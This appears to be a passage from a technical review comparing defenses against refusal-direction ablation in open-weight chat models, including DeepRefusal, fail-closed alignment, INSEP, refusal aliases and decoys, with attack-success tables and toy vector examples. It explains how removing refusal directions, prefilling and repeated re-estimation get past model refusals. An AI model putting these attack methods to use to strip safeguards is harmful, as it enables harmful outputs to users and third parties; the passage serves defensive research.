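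h′ = h − Q × M × r(r·h)

At the researchers' setting of p = 0.5, this removes the component from about a quarter of the activations, or roughly 800 of 3,200 for a 100-token text in a 32-layer model. The method also randomly removes the component from the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs in the same way. Because the refusal component is missing at unpredictable places, the model has to learn to refuse regardless of where it is missing.

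DeepRefusal also trains on examples that contain the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal. These examples target prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply.

The researchers tested ablation with the original model's direction and with one re-estimated from each trained model. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Refusal training used the same data but did not remove directions or add harmful openings.

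| Model and training | Old direction removed | Re-estimated direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 70.8 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal training | 20.7 | 73.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-7B, refusal training | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Gemma-7B, DeepRefusal | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Removing the re-estimated refusal direction from the defended Llama-2-7B still gets harmful answers to more than a third of requests, although the defense is perfect against removal of the old direction.

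The same gap appeared in Llama-3-8B when the researchers varied the removal probability p. At p = 0.3, the attack success rate was 11.1% when the attack removed the old direction and 73.5% when it removed the re-estimated one, so training had mostly moved the refusal direction. At p = 0.5, the two rates were 0.4% and 3.3%. Over-refusal also rose with p, from 20.0% without removal during training to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1. Robustness rose sharply between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, but the researchers didn't repeat the training with other random seeds, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

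### One fixed direction or many changing ones

Xie and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the direction to remove. All the versions below started from Llama-3-8B, and the figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Version of DeepRefusal | Old direction removed | Re-estimated direction removed | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A separate direction for each layer | 74.5 | 77.4 | 0.4 |
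| Directions recomputed during training | 69.3 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| One fixed direction, no harmful openings | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.7 |

One fixed direction worked far better than the alternatives. This is surprising because ReFAT recomputes a separate direction for each layer and still made ablation less successful in the same model.

Xie and colleagues report that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed at least one of two tests, inducing refusal when added and stopping it when removed. The fixed direction had passed both tests before training began. Removing a vector that has little to do with refusal doesn't force the model to change, because it can keep refusing through its original direction at a low training loss. ReFAT also removes directions from most of the network at once, while DeepRefusal leaves about three-quarters of the activations alone, so removing a poorly estimated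 direction may have even less effect in DeepRefusal.

The recomputed version also did badly against prefilling, at 76.2%, close to the 83.7% for the version that never saw harmful openings. Changing the direction shouldn't cancel the benefit of training on those openings, so something else probably went wrong in that run. The comparison is better evidence about this implementation than about recomputed directions in general.

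A model that resists ablation evidently won't necessarily refuse later in a reply. As the last row shows, it can keep refusing every time its re-estimated refusal direction is removed and still answer most harmful requests once someone writes the first few words of the reply.

The researchers also attacked the defended Llama-3-8B with directions built in other ways, including two constructions that Wollschläger and colleagues used. Attack success fell from 90.6% to 0.0% for a direction orthogonal to the difference in means, and from 46.8% to 0.0% for a representationally independent direction. They describe this as robustness to multi-directional constructions, but each attack removed only one direction, so a model with one backup refusal direction could withstand all of them.

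### Fail-closed alignment

A lock fails closed if it stays locked when one of its parts breaks. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Zachary Coalson and Sanghyun Hong argue that refusal should also fail closed, and that in current models it fails open. They removed the difference-in-means direction from four chat models with no added defense and measured how often the models answered 200 requests harmfully. The rate rose from 1.0% to 66.5% in Llama-2-7B, from 2.5% to 92.0% in Llama-3-8B, from 2.0% to 91.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 1.5% to 60.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

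These results cover only older models that answer without reasoning first. Winninger had to remove at least three directions from Qwen 3 8B before more than half of its answers were harmful, so refusal is harder to remove from some undefended models.

Fail-closed alignment trains a model in ten rounds. Each round has four parts:

1. Search the current model for a refusal direction, using the gradient-based optimization of Wollschläger and colleagues with the difference in means as a starting point.
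2. Add it to the directions from earlier rounds, and compute an orthonormal basis for the subspace that they all span. The basis vectors are the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts while removing that whole subspace from its activations at every layer and token position.
4. In the same training steps, keep its answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model, with nothing removed.

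The removal in the third part is:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here Qᵀh contains the components of h along the basis vectors, and multiplying by Q combines them back into a vector. With one direction, this is ordinary directional ablation.

The total loss adds two terms with equal weight:

loss = −ln P(refusal, with the subspace removed) + KL(original model's predictions, current model's predictions)

The second term discourages the model from refusing everything. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the tokens of answers to harmless prompts, including 200 from XSTest. The original model generates the training refusals and answers, because text from another model could teach a new style instead of a new refusal signal. The only exception is Llama-2-7B, which refuses so many XSTest prompts before this training that the researchers used Llama-3-8B's answers to those prompts.

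### Two rounds with small vectors

Suppose activations have three numbers, every harmless prompt gives (0, 0, 0), and the model refuses if any number is above 1.5. Before training, every harmful prompt gives (4, 0, 0). The first search for a refusal direction finds r₁ = (1, 0, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 0, 0) and the model complies, so training has to add a refusal signal along another direction. If training moves harmful prompts to (4, 3, 0), removing r₁ leaves (0, 3, 0) and the model still refuses.

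The second search starts from this new model and finds r₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), the unit vector along (4, 3, 0). Removing r₂ returns harmful prompts to (0, 0, 0). r₂ overlaps with r₁, and their dot product is 0.8. To build the basis, the method subtracts r₂'s component along r₁, leaving (0, 0.6, 0), and scales the result to length one. The columns of Q are then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). For h = (4, 3, 0), Qᵀh is (4, 3), QQᵀh is (4, 3, 0), and h′ is (0, 0, 0).

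Removing the subspace sets the first two numbers to zero, so the model can refuse only by using the third. If training moves harmful prompts to (4, 3, 2), the removal leaves (0, 0, 2), and the model refuses.

The second round removes both directions because, if it removed only r₂, the model could return to the first number by moving harmful prompts to (5, 0, 0). Removing r₂ from that leaves (1.8, −2.4, 0), whose first number is still above the threshold. The model would meet the training objective without learning a new signal, and removing r₁ would again end refusal.

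### Results against jailbreak prompts

Coalson and Hong trained five models and tested them with six jailbreak methods, including automated searches for text that defeats refusal, rewriting by a second model, templates written by people, and requests with their word order reversed. Three of the methods searched for prompts directly against each defended model. The table gives the average attack success rate against each model and the share of 50 XSTest prompts it answered, both in percent.

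| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | XSTest answered before | XSTest answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2 | 1.0 | 72 | 46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9 | 0.5 | 98 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9 | 1.1 | 98 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5 | 4.6 | 100 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 | 1.1 | 94 | 96 |

The average attack success rate across models was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for latent adversarial training and 3.3% for DeepRefusal. The difference from latent adversarial training was not quite statistically significant.

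Fail-closed training has a clearer advantage on harmless prompts. Coalson and Hong report an average compliance rate of 88.5%, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other defenses. The 88.5% averages results on XSTest and on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, which the trained models nearly always answer. On XSTest alone, the average fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. The training data included XSTest prompts other than those used for testing, which probably made this benchmark easier than an unfamiliar one.

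Some attacks still worked after training. Reversing the word order succeeded on 21.5% of requests to Gemma-2-9B. Prefilling, which starts the model's reply with harmful text, succeeded on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, close to the rate for the version of DeepRefusal trained without harmful openings. So for this model, removing ten directions during training protected against prefilling no better than removing one. Prefilling success rates varied among the other models, and three of the five stayed at or below 5.5%.

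Each weight update takes about two forward and two backward passes, compared with one of each for ordinary fine-tuning and 11 for the adversarial methods. Total compute also depends on the number of updates. The method trains on 97,000 examples, in ten rounds of 9,700, while DeepRefusal makes one pass over 6,500. Coalson and Hong found that using a quarter of the data per round worked nearly as well on Gemma-2-2B, with 2.2% attack success instead of 1.1%, and that most of the benefit came by the sixth or seventh round.

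### Removing the learned directions

Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama-3-8B gave an attack success rate of 1%, compared with 97% for the version trained with only the latest direction removed in each round.

The 97% figure suggests that removing ten directions doesn't by itself destroy a model's ability to write, because the comparison version still produced harmful answers after losing ten of its own. Without that comparison, the 1% could mean that the removal had broken the model.

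Coalson and Hong call the directions "causally independent," which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Several of the directions can induce refusal when added alone, but so can several in the comparison model, which has none of the redundancy. Coalson and Hong removed the directions only cumulatively (r₁, then r₁ and r₂, and so on), never r₅ or r₈ alone, and they didn't test for representational independence.

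It is also unclear whether all ten directions carry refusal. On harmful prompts, the finished Llama model's activations had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with the first five directions, compared with 0.03 or less on harmless prompts. The similarities with the last five were near zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds push refusal into nonlinear mechanisms that a single direction can't capture.

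A simpler explanation is that the later searches found little new. The search accepts a direction of length one if its component outside the span of earlier directions is longer than 0.00001, so a late direction could lie almost entirely within that span. The researchers measured cosines only for the new component, which would be close to noise in such a direction.

Successful training may also make the search harder. The search looks for a single direction whose removal ends refusal in the current model, with all the earlier signals still in place. Once the model has a real backup, no such direction should exist, and the optimizer returns the one that comes closest. Removing the earlier directions before searching would be a more reliable way to find what remains.

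The first five directions seem to matter during attacks. Jailbreak prompts weakened them by 10% to 58%. Two of the jailbreak methods weakened the first two directions by more than half but the next three by only 25% to 45%, so some of the refusal signal remained.

### Directions estimated from the finished model

In the toy example, the model that gives (4, 3, 2) still refuses without r₁ and r₂. But its difference in means now points along (4, 3, 2), so removing that one direction eliminates the whole difference. A model can therefore pass the cumulative test on its training directions and still stop refusing when it loses a single re-estimated direction.

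Coalson and Hong ran this test on four finished models. They estimated one direction as a difference in means and another by optimization, then removed each separately. The table shows the higher of the two attack success rates, in percent. "Augmented refusal training" trains on harmful openings followed by refusals, without removing any directions.

| Defense | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
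|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 60.0 |
| Augmented refusal training | 6.5 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 42.5 |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 7.0 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 2.5 | 37.5 | 22.0 | 9.0 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The finished models mostly keep refusing after the direction is removed, unlike the toy model. Different harmful requests may trigger different signals, as in Case C, or the signals may appear at different layers. Llama-3-8B is the exception. Removing the difference-in-means direction had no effect on it, but removing the optimized direction led it to give harmful answers to 17.0% of requests. Testing with the difference in means alone would have missed this.

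On Llama-3-8B, two defenses that never remove a refusal direction resisted ablation about as well as the fail-closed version. Their scores may reflect general caution more than redundancy, because the version with augmented refusal training answered only 26% of the borderline requests in XSTest and the embedding-trained version only 18%, compared with 92% for the fail-closed version. The fail-closed version is also the only defense in the table that kept ablation's success rate below 20% on all four models.

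Coalson and Hong's results for DeepRefusal conflict with those of Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues measured 0.2% for Llama-3-8B and 36.9% for Llama-2-7B with re-estimated directions, while Coalson and Hong found up to 37.5% for Llama-3-8B and up to 2.5% for Llama-2-7B. Estimates for latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B also range from 45.0% (Yu and colleagues) to 91.0% (Xie and colleagues). The studies used different prompts, judges and versions of ablation, so a difference of ten or twenty points between defenses in separate papers means little. Comparisons within one study are more informative.

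### Whether this adds dimensions to refusal

Fail-closed alignment has the best case of any training method so far for having added a dimension, judged by the conditions set out earlier. Its models usually keep refusing after a re-estimated direction is removed, and without intervention they still answer most harmless requests and keep their general abilities. One direction controls refusal in the undefended versions of these models but not in the trained versions, so training has probably raised their steering dimensionality above one.

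How many dimensions refusal occupies after this training is unknown. Surviving the removal of ten directions doesn't establish that there are at least eleven, because the model was trained to refuse without those ten, and some of them may never have carried refusal. When Coalson and Hong estimated directions from the finished models, they removed only one at a time. The missing experiment would estimate a direction from the finished model, remove it, estimate another from what remained, and repeat until refusal failed or the output became incoherent. If refusal in Llama-3-8B collapsed after two or three such steps, the training would have added a few backup directions but no general resistance to ablation. Winninger's method, which finds several directions at once, would offer a second check.

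ReFAT and fail-closed alignment both remove directions only on harmful prompts during training, so in the training data a missing direction always coincides with a prompt the model should refuse. The model could therefore learn to refuse whenever a direction is missing, without learning a second way to recognize harmful requests. Ablating the direction would then make the model refuse everything, which is still a form of protection but not redundancy.

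The tests with re-estimated directions make this shortcut less likely, since those removals differ from the ones in training. A direct test would measure how often the models refuse harmless requests during ablation, but neither study reports this rate.

Coalson and Hong tested one kind of damage that training had not prepared the models for. They switched off individual neurons that were active on harmful prompts but unimportant on harmless ones. In three of the four undefended models, this raised attack success to at least 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. The fail-closed models lost about 19% before attack success first passed 85%. After training, refusal seems to depend either on more of the network or on parts that the model also needs for other work. Either would make refusal harder to remove without losing accuracy, but only the first would count as redundancy.

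## Hiding the direction, and a comparison of defenses on eight models

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment estimate a refusal direction and train the model to refuse without it. Other defenses are meant to make the direction hard to estimate. A model protected this way can pass the same ablation tests without having more refusal directions than before.

Suppose every harmless prompt gives (0, 0), half of the harmful prompts give (3, 0), and the other half give (−3, 0). The model refuses if the first number is above 1.5 or below −1.5. The two harmful halves cancel, so the difference in means is (0, 0). With real, noisy prompts, the estimate would point in an arbitrary direction, and removing it from a vector of thousands of numbers would have almost no effect. But removing the first axis ends refusal on every prompt, so this model does have a single refusal direction, which the usual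 estimate misses. In Case C, by contrast, removing any one direction still leaves the model refusing some prompts.

### How INSEP reduces separability

INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose, trains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means. It projects each activation at the final prompt token onto that direction and computes:

d = (difference between the two average projections)² / (sum of the two variances)

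If harmful prompts average 4 and harmless ones average 0, and both variances are 1, then d = 16/2 = 8. If the harmful average falls to 1, then d = 1/2 = 0.5. Training can't lower d just by shrinking the activations. At a tenth of the size, the gap in the first example would be 0.4 and each variance would be 0.01, so d would still be 8.

INSEP recomputes the direction for each batch of prompts and lowers d at the layer where it is largest. Three further losses train the model to reproduce the original model's refusals, to reproduce the original model's answers to harmless prompts, and to refuse even after a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". Training lasts 150 steps and changes only a small adapter.

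An average can hide a group of prompts that are still easy to tell apart, so INSEP chooses its training prompts adversarially. At each step, it draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and finds an axis along which the harmful ones lie far from the harmless average, relative to their spread. It then picks the 64 of each kind that are most separable along that axis. Suppose four harmful prompts have values 2, 3, 5 and 6, and four harmless ones have 0, 1, 3 and 4. For all eight, d is 4/5 = 0.8. For the harmful pair (5, 6) and the harmless pair (0, 1), d is 25/0.5 = 50, so training would concentrate on those four prompts.

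Checking every choice of 64 from 128 would be infeasible, since there are about 10³⁷ subsets of each kind. But the best subset is always 64 consecutive entries in the sorted list, because a gap adds to the variance. That leaves 65 candidates for each kind and 4,225 pairs.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score after removing the difference in means was 0.80 without a defense and 0.05 with INSEP. When Brugere and colleagues dropped the separability loss and chose prompts at random, the score was 0.43. So about half the improvement came from the behavioral losses, which resemble ordinary refusal training, and the other half from hiding the direction.

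### Aliases and decoys

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) edits a model's weights directly, without training. The edit changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they write a random vector, the alias, in place of a refusal component. It then adjusts the later-layer matrices that read from the residual stream so that the model responds to the alias as it did to the original component.

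Suppose a block writes (4, 1, 0), the refusal direction is (1, 0, 0) and the alias is (0, 0, 1). After the edit, the block writes (0, 1, 4) and later blocks read the refusal signal from the third number instead of the first, so the model behaves as before. A single alias doesn't hide the signal, because harmful and harmless prompts now differ in the third number and re-estimating the difference in means would give the new direction. Truong edits many layers with random aliases, so a direction estimated at one layer may match the directions at few other layers. This could explain why the method gives some protection.

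After the edit, Truong re-estimated the refusal direction and removed it. The refusal score in the table is in points, not percent, and can be negative. The exam scores are for the models with no direction removed.

| Model | Refusal score before removal | Refusal score after removal | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3-8B with aliases | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
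| Gemma-2-9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | 74.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B with aliases | 7.20 | −1.31 | 69.3 | 33.6 |

The aliases raised the score after removal by 2.16 points in Llama and 14.70 in Gemma. Gemma's score stayed negative, and the model lost more than a third of its accuracy on grade-school math. These points are hard to translate into behavior because the undefended Llama model kept a clearly positive score after removal, although other studies got harmful answers from it on about nine requests in ten. The rates of harmful answers in Truong's paper are 1% to 2% both with and without aliases, so they seem to describe the models before removal.

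Brugere and colleagues reimplemented the method and tested it on seven models. On Llama-3.2-1B, the harm score after removing one direction was 0.30 with the method and 0.45 without it, and 98.5% of replies remained coherent. On Gemma-2-2B, the score fell to 0.01, but only 19% of replies were coherent, and the MMLU score dropped from 58% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The method seems to partially protect some models and break others. Truong acknowledges that the edit makes the direction harder to locate but does not strengthen it.

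Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a false signal instead of moving the real one. They rewrite a few little-used MLP neurons so that a harmful prompt triggers a large vector, the decoy, at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose harmful prompts have a refusal component of 4 and a decoy component of 20, and harmless prompts have neither. The difference in means is then (4, 20), and its cosine with the true refusal direction is about 0.2.

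A low cosine does not guarantee that refusal survives. Removing the direction of (4, 20) from an activation of (4, 20) leaves (0, 0), so the refusal component disappears along with the decoy. An activation of (4, 0), which has no decoy, keeps 3.85 of its 4 units of refusal. The protection therefore probably depends on where in the network the decoy appears and how its size varies between prompts. In this method, the decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal component. Simpler edits, such as rotating the refusal direction, failed once Muhamed and colleagues re-estimated the direction, with attack success rates of 68% to 92%.

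With decoys in Llama-3-8B, removing a re-estimated direction produced harmful answers to 1.8% of requests, compared with 85.1% without a defense. The rate with decoys was below 10% in all six model families tested.

### The benchmark

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defenses on eight chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each defense with three random seeds and used five kinds of attack:

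- removing the difference in means
- removing the same direction with an offset
- removing several locally estimated directions together
- an automated search over edits to the weights
- writing the opening of the model's reply (prefilling)

They repeated each of the first three attacks with three samples of prompts, which gives nine measurements for each defense and model. Testing several attacks is useful because, according to their survey, earlier work had tested defenses against at most one ablation-type attack.

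The table gives averages over the eight models. Harm is the average score from a StrongREJECT classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three columns average the paper's figures for each model with nothing removed.

| Defense | Harm, one direction removed | Harm, several removed | Coherence (%) | Over-refusal (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.418 | 99.6 | 6.1 | 64.3 |
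| Representation rerouting | 0.281 | 0.242 | 89.8 | 11.4 | 63.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.436 | 0.139 | 88.5 | 24.0 | 60.1 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.518 | 98.5 | 5.0 | 64.3 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.113 | 98.4 | 10.5 | 62.9 |

INSEP has the lowest harm in both columns, at a small cost in general ability and some additional over-refusal. The averages conceal large differences between models, as the harm scores after removing one direction show:

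| Model | None | Rerouting | Latent training | ReFAT | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
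| Qwen3 14B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

Rerouting, which pushes activations on harmful text away from their original values, made almost no difference in four of the models. It lowered harm the most in Mistral 7B, but only 62% of that model's replies were coherent. The rerouting settings may be the problem, since Brugere and colleagues ran every defense at its published defaults. When they searched 100 configurations on Qwen2.5-7B, rerouting's best overall score rose from 0.46 to 0.76.

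Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while training it to behave safely, gave little protection on average against the removal of a single direction. Abbas and colleagues found the same for the untargeted version in Llama-2 7B, and this benchmark extends the result to the targeted version. The near-zero harm score for Llama-3.2 1B is misleading because that model also refused most harmless prompts.

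### Why ReFAT did worse than no defense

After one direction was removed, ReFAT's harm score was higher than the undefended model's in five of the eight models, even though ReFAT trains models to withstand ablation. Yu and colleagues had reported large reductions with the same method.

ReFAT's additional fine-tuning seems to have weakened these models' safety in general. It raised the average harm score under the prefilling attack from 0.34 to 0.50, even though that attack doesn't use a refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues had to reimplement ReFAT because its developers released no code, so differences in data or settings may have affected the results.

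Muhamed and colleagues got better results from a published ReFAT checkpoint of Llama-3-8B, which gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests after one removal. In the models they trained themselves, the rate ranged from 0% for Yi-1.5-9B to 57.6% for Mistral-7B. So ReFAT can work, but its published settings don't transfer reliably to other models.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

Brugere and colleagues rank their own method first, using a composite score that they designed:

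composite = (1 − average harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU score kept, at most 1)

The formula penalizes models that look safe because they are broken. The latent-trained version of Llama-3.2 1B has an average harm score of 0.003, but its composite score is 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66, or about 0.09. INSEP's composite score averages 0.80, followed by rerouting at 0.56, while the undefended models average 0.47.

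The comparison's design favors INSEP in at least two ways. INSEP trains directly against prefilling, unlike most of the competing defenses, and its training prompts overlap heavily with those the attacks use to estimate refusal directions. Neither advantage seems to explain the overall result. INSEP still ranks first on seven of the eight models without prefilling. On Llama-3.2-1B, when the attack estimated the direction from a separate set of prompts, INSEP's harm score was only 0.03, compared with 0.49 for the undefended model.

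The attacks are a larger concern. Removing one direction from the undefended Gemma-2-2B gave a harm score of only 0.12, while Coalson and Hong got harmful answers to 91% of requests from that model in a similar test. Withstanding such a weak attack is little evidence that a defense works. The automated search is a better test. Its harm score averaged 0.82 on the undefended models and 0.08 after INSEP. But the search builds on the difference in means, the estimate that INSEP spoils.

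*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recounts a similar problem with defenses for image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a family of these defenses appeared robust because of flawed evaluation, and later work made adapting the attack to the defense a requirement. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who re-optimizes a direction on the defended model. They also report that ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples defeats every defense they tried, including INSEP.

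### One direction against several

The two harm columns can't be used to tell how many directions refusal needs, because the two attacks estimate their directions differently. A model can therefore withstand either attack and fail the other. In the undefended Qwen2.5-7B, removing one direction gave a harm score of 0.80, while removing several gave only 0.20. If the larger set contained the same direction, removing it should have disabled refusal at least as well, unless the additional removals damaged the replies.

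The claim that rerouting withstands the removal of one direction but not of several comes from an earlier attack study that Brugere and colleagues cite. Their averages don't show this pattern, at 0.28 for removing one direction and 0.24 for removing several. In the best configuration from their search on Qwen2.5-7B, the pattern was reversed, with 0.82 for one direction and 0.03 for several.

INSEP is slightly more vulnerable to the removal of several directions, which is the strongest of the five attacks on four of the eight models. Brugere and colleagues suggest this is because INSEP's loss acts only on the difference in means, not on the local directions. This fits the idea that part of the refusal signal remains in directions that their main estimate misses, but a gap between 0.08 and 0.11 is weak evidence.

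### What carries refusal after INSEP

Brugere and colleagues measured what INSEP did to the activations of Llama-3.2-1B at layer 8. They scored each direction by the probability that a random harmful prompt lies further along it than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. INSEP lowered the score for the difference in means from 0.997 to 0.488. But another linear direction, which takes into account how much prompts vary along each axis, still separated the two groups with a score of 0.999.

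In the defended model, removing the direction that best separates the prompts gave a harm score of 0.04, about the same as removing the difference in means. In the undefended model, removing it gave 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the difference in means. So the direction that separates prompts best is not the one that refusal depends on most. The best-separating direction already separated the groups at the first layer of the original model, which suggests that it tracks the content of the prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly cautions that early separation may come from differences in wording between datasets.

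Other studies also find that a model can represent harm without using that representation to refuse. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the single direction most aligned with harm had almost no effect on refusal when it was transplanted between prompts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and by refusal at the template tokens that follow.

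There are at least three explanations for why an INSEP model still refuses:

- **A direction that the estimate misses.** As in the example with (3, 0) and (−3, 0), one direction might still control refusal even though the averages coincide. The signal could also sit at a different token position, because INSEP trains only on the last one.
- **Several directions.** Different harmful prompts might trigger different signals, as in Case C.
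- **A nonlinear mechanism.** Suppose harmful activations point in random directions across 100 dimensions and have length 5, harmless ones have length 1, and the model refuses when the length is above 3. Removing five directions shortens a typical harmful activation only to about 4.9. Ending most refusals would take the removal of more than 60.

Brugere and colleagues found that the length of an activation doesn't separate the groups in INSEP models, which makes this nonlinear mechanism unlikely but doesn't rule out others. Some evidence suggests that the estimate misses a signal at other positions. When the attacks searched the last five token positions of Llama-3.2-1B, the worst harm score rose to 0.33, from about 0.15 in the main benchmark. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered it to 0.13.

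### A test that separates hiding from redundancy

A gradient search for a refusal direction in the defended model, like Wollschläger and colleagues used, would test the first explanation. If removing one optimized direction ended refusal while the replies stayed coherent, INSEP would have hidden a direction without adding new ones. If the search failed, the next step would be to repeatedly estimate a direction and remove it, a test that fail-closed models also still need. That would suggest a small subspace if refusal ended after a few rounds, or a nonlinear or widely distributed mechanism if it survived many.

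Repeated removal can't by itself distinguish a hidden direction from several real ones. If refusal ends in the third round, the first two directions may have been decoys that hid the third, or all three may have carried refusal. Removing only the third direction would help settle this. If refusal ended, removing that direction would have been enough all along, but if refusal continued, the earlier directions must have served as backups.

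Muhamed and colleagues tested several defenses on Llama-3-8B with up to eight rounds of re-estimation. The table gives attack success rates in percent. For decoys, the first figure is for a version with one decoy per layer, and the second is for a version with eight groups of decoys, designed for repeated removal.

| Defense | One direction removed | Highest rate over eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
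| Representation rerouting | 1.1 | 75 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 60 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 65 |

All three defenses almost completely withstood the first removal but failed on most requests in a later round. General damage to the models can't easily explain the later failures, because a reply counts as a success only if it is harmful. Instruction following did get worse, though, with MT-Bench scores falling from between 7 and 8 to 5.9 for rerouting, 5.8 for decoys and 4.0 for ReFAT by the eighth round.

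Removing eight or fewer directions per layer disabled most refusals in these models. Muhamed and colleagues don't report removing only the later directions, so ReFAT's result could reflect either a hidden direction or a few backup directions. The benchmark of INSEP doesn't include a test of this kind.
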